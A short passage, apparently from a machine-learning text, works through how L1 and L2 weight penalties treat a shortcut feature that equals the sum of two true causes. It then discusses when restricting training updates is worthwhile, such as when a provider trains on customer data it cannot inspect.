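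Suppose, for example, that an outcome is the sum of two causes, u₁ + u₂, and a shortcut s happens to equal that sum in the training data. A model needs two weights of 1 to use the causes but only one to use the shortcut, so a penalty on the weights' absolute values puts all the weight on the shortcut. A penalty on their squares gives the shortcut a weight of 2/3 and each cause 1/3. Strengthening either penalty shrinks the intended features along with the shortcut, but a few examples in which s differs from u₁ + u₂ would reveal which features to use.

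Restricting updates makes the most sense when none of these repairs is available, for example when a provider must train on a customer's data without inspecting it. The provider should also know roughly where the unwanted change would occur, control the whole training run, and be able to measure the outcome.
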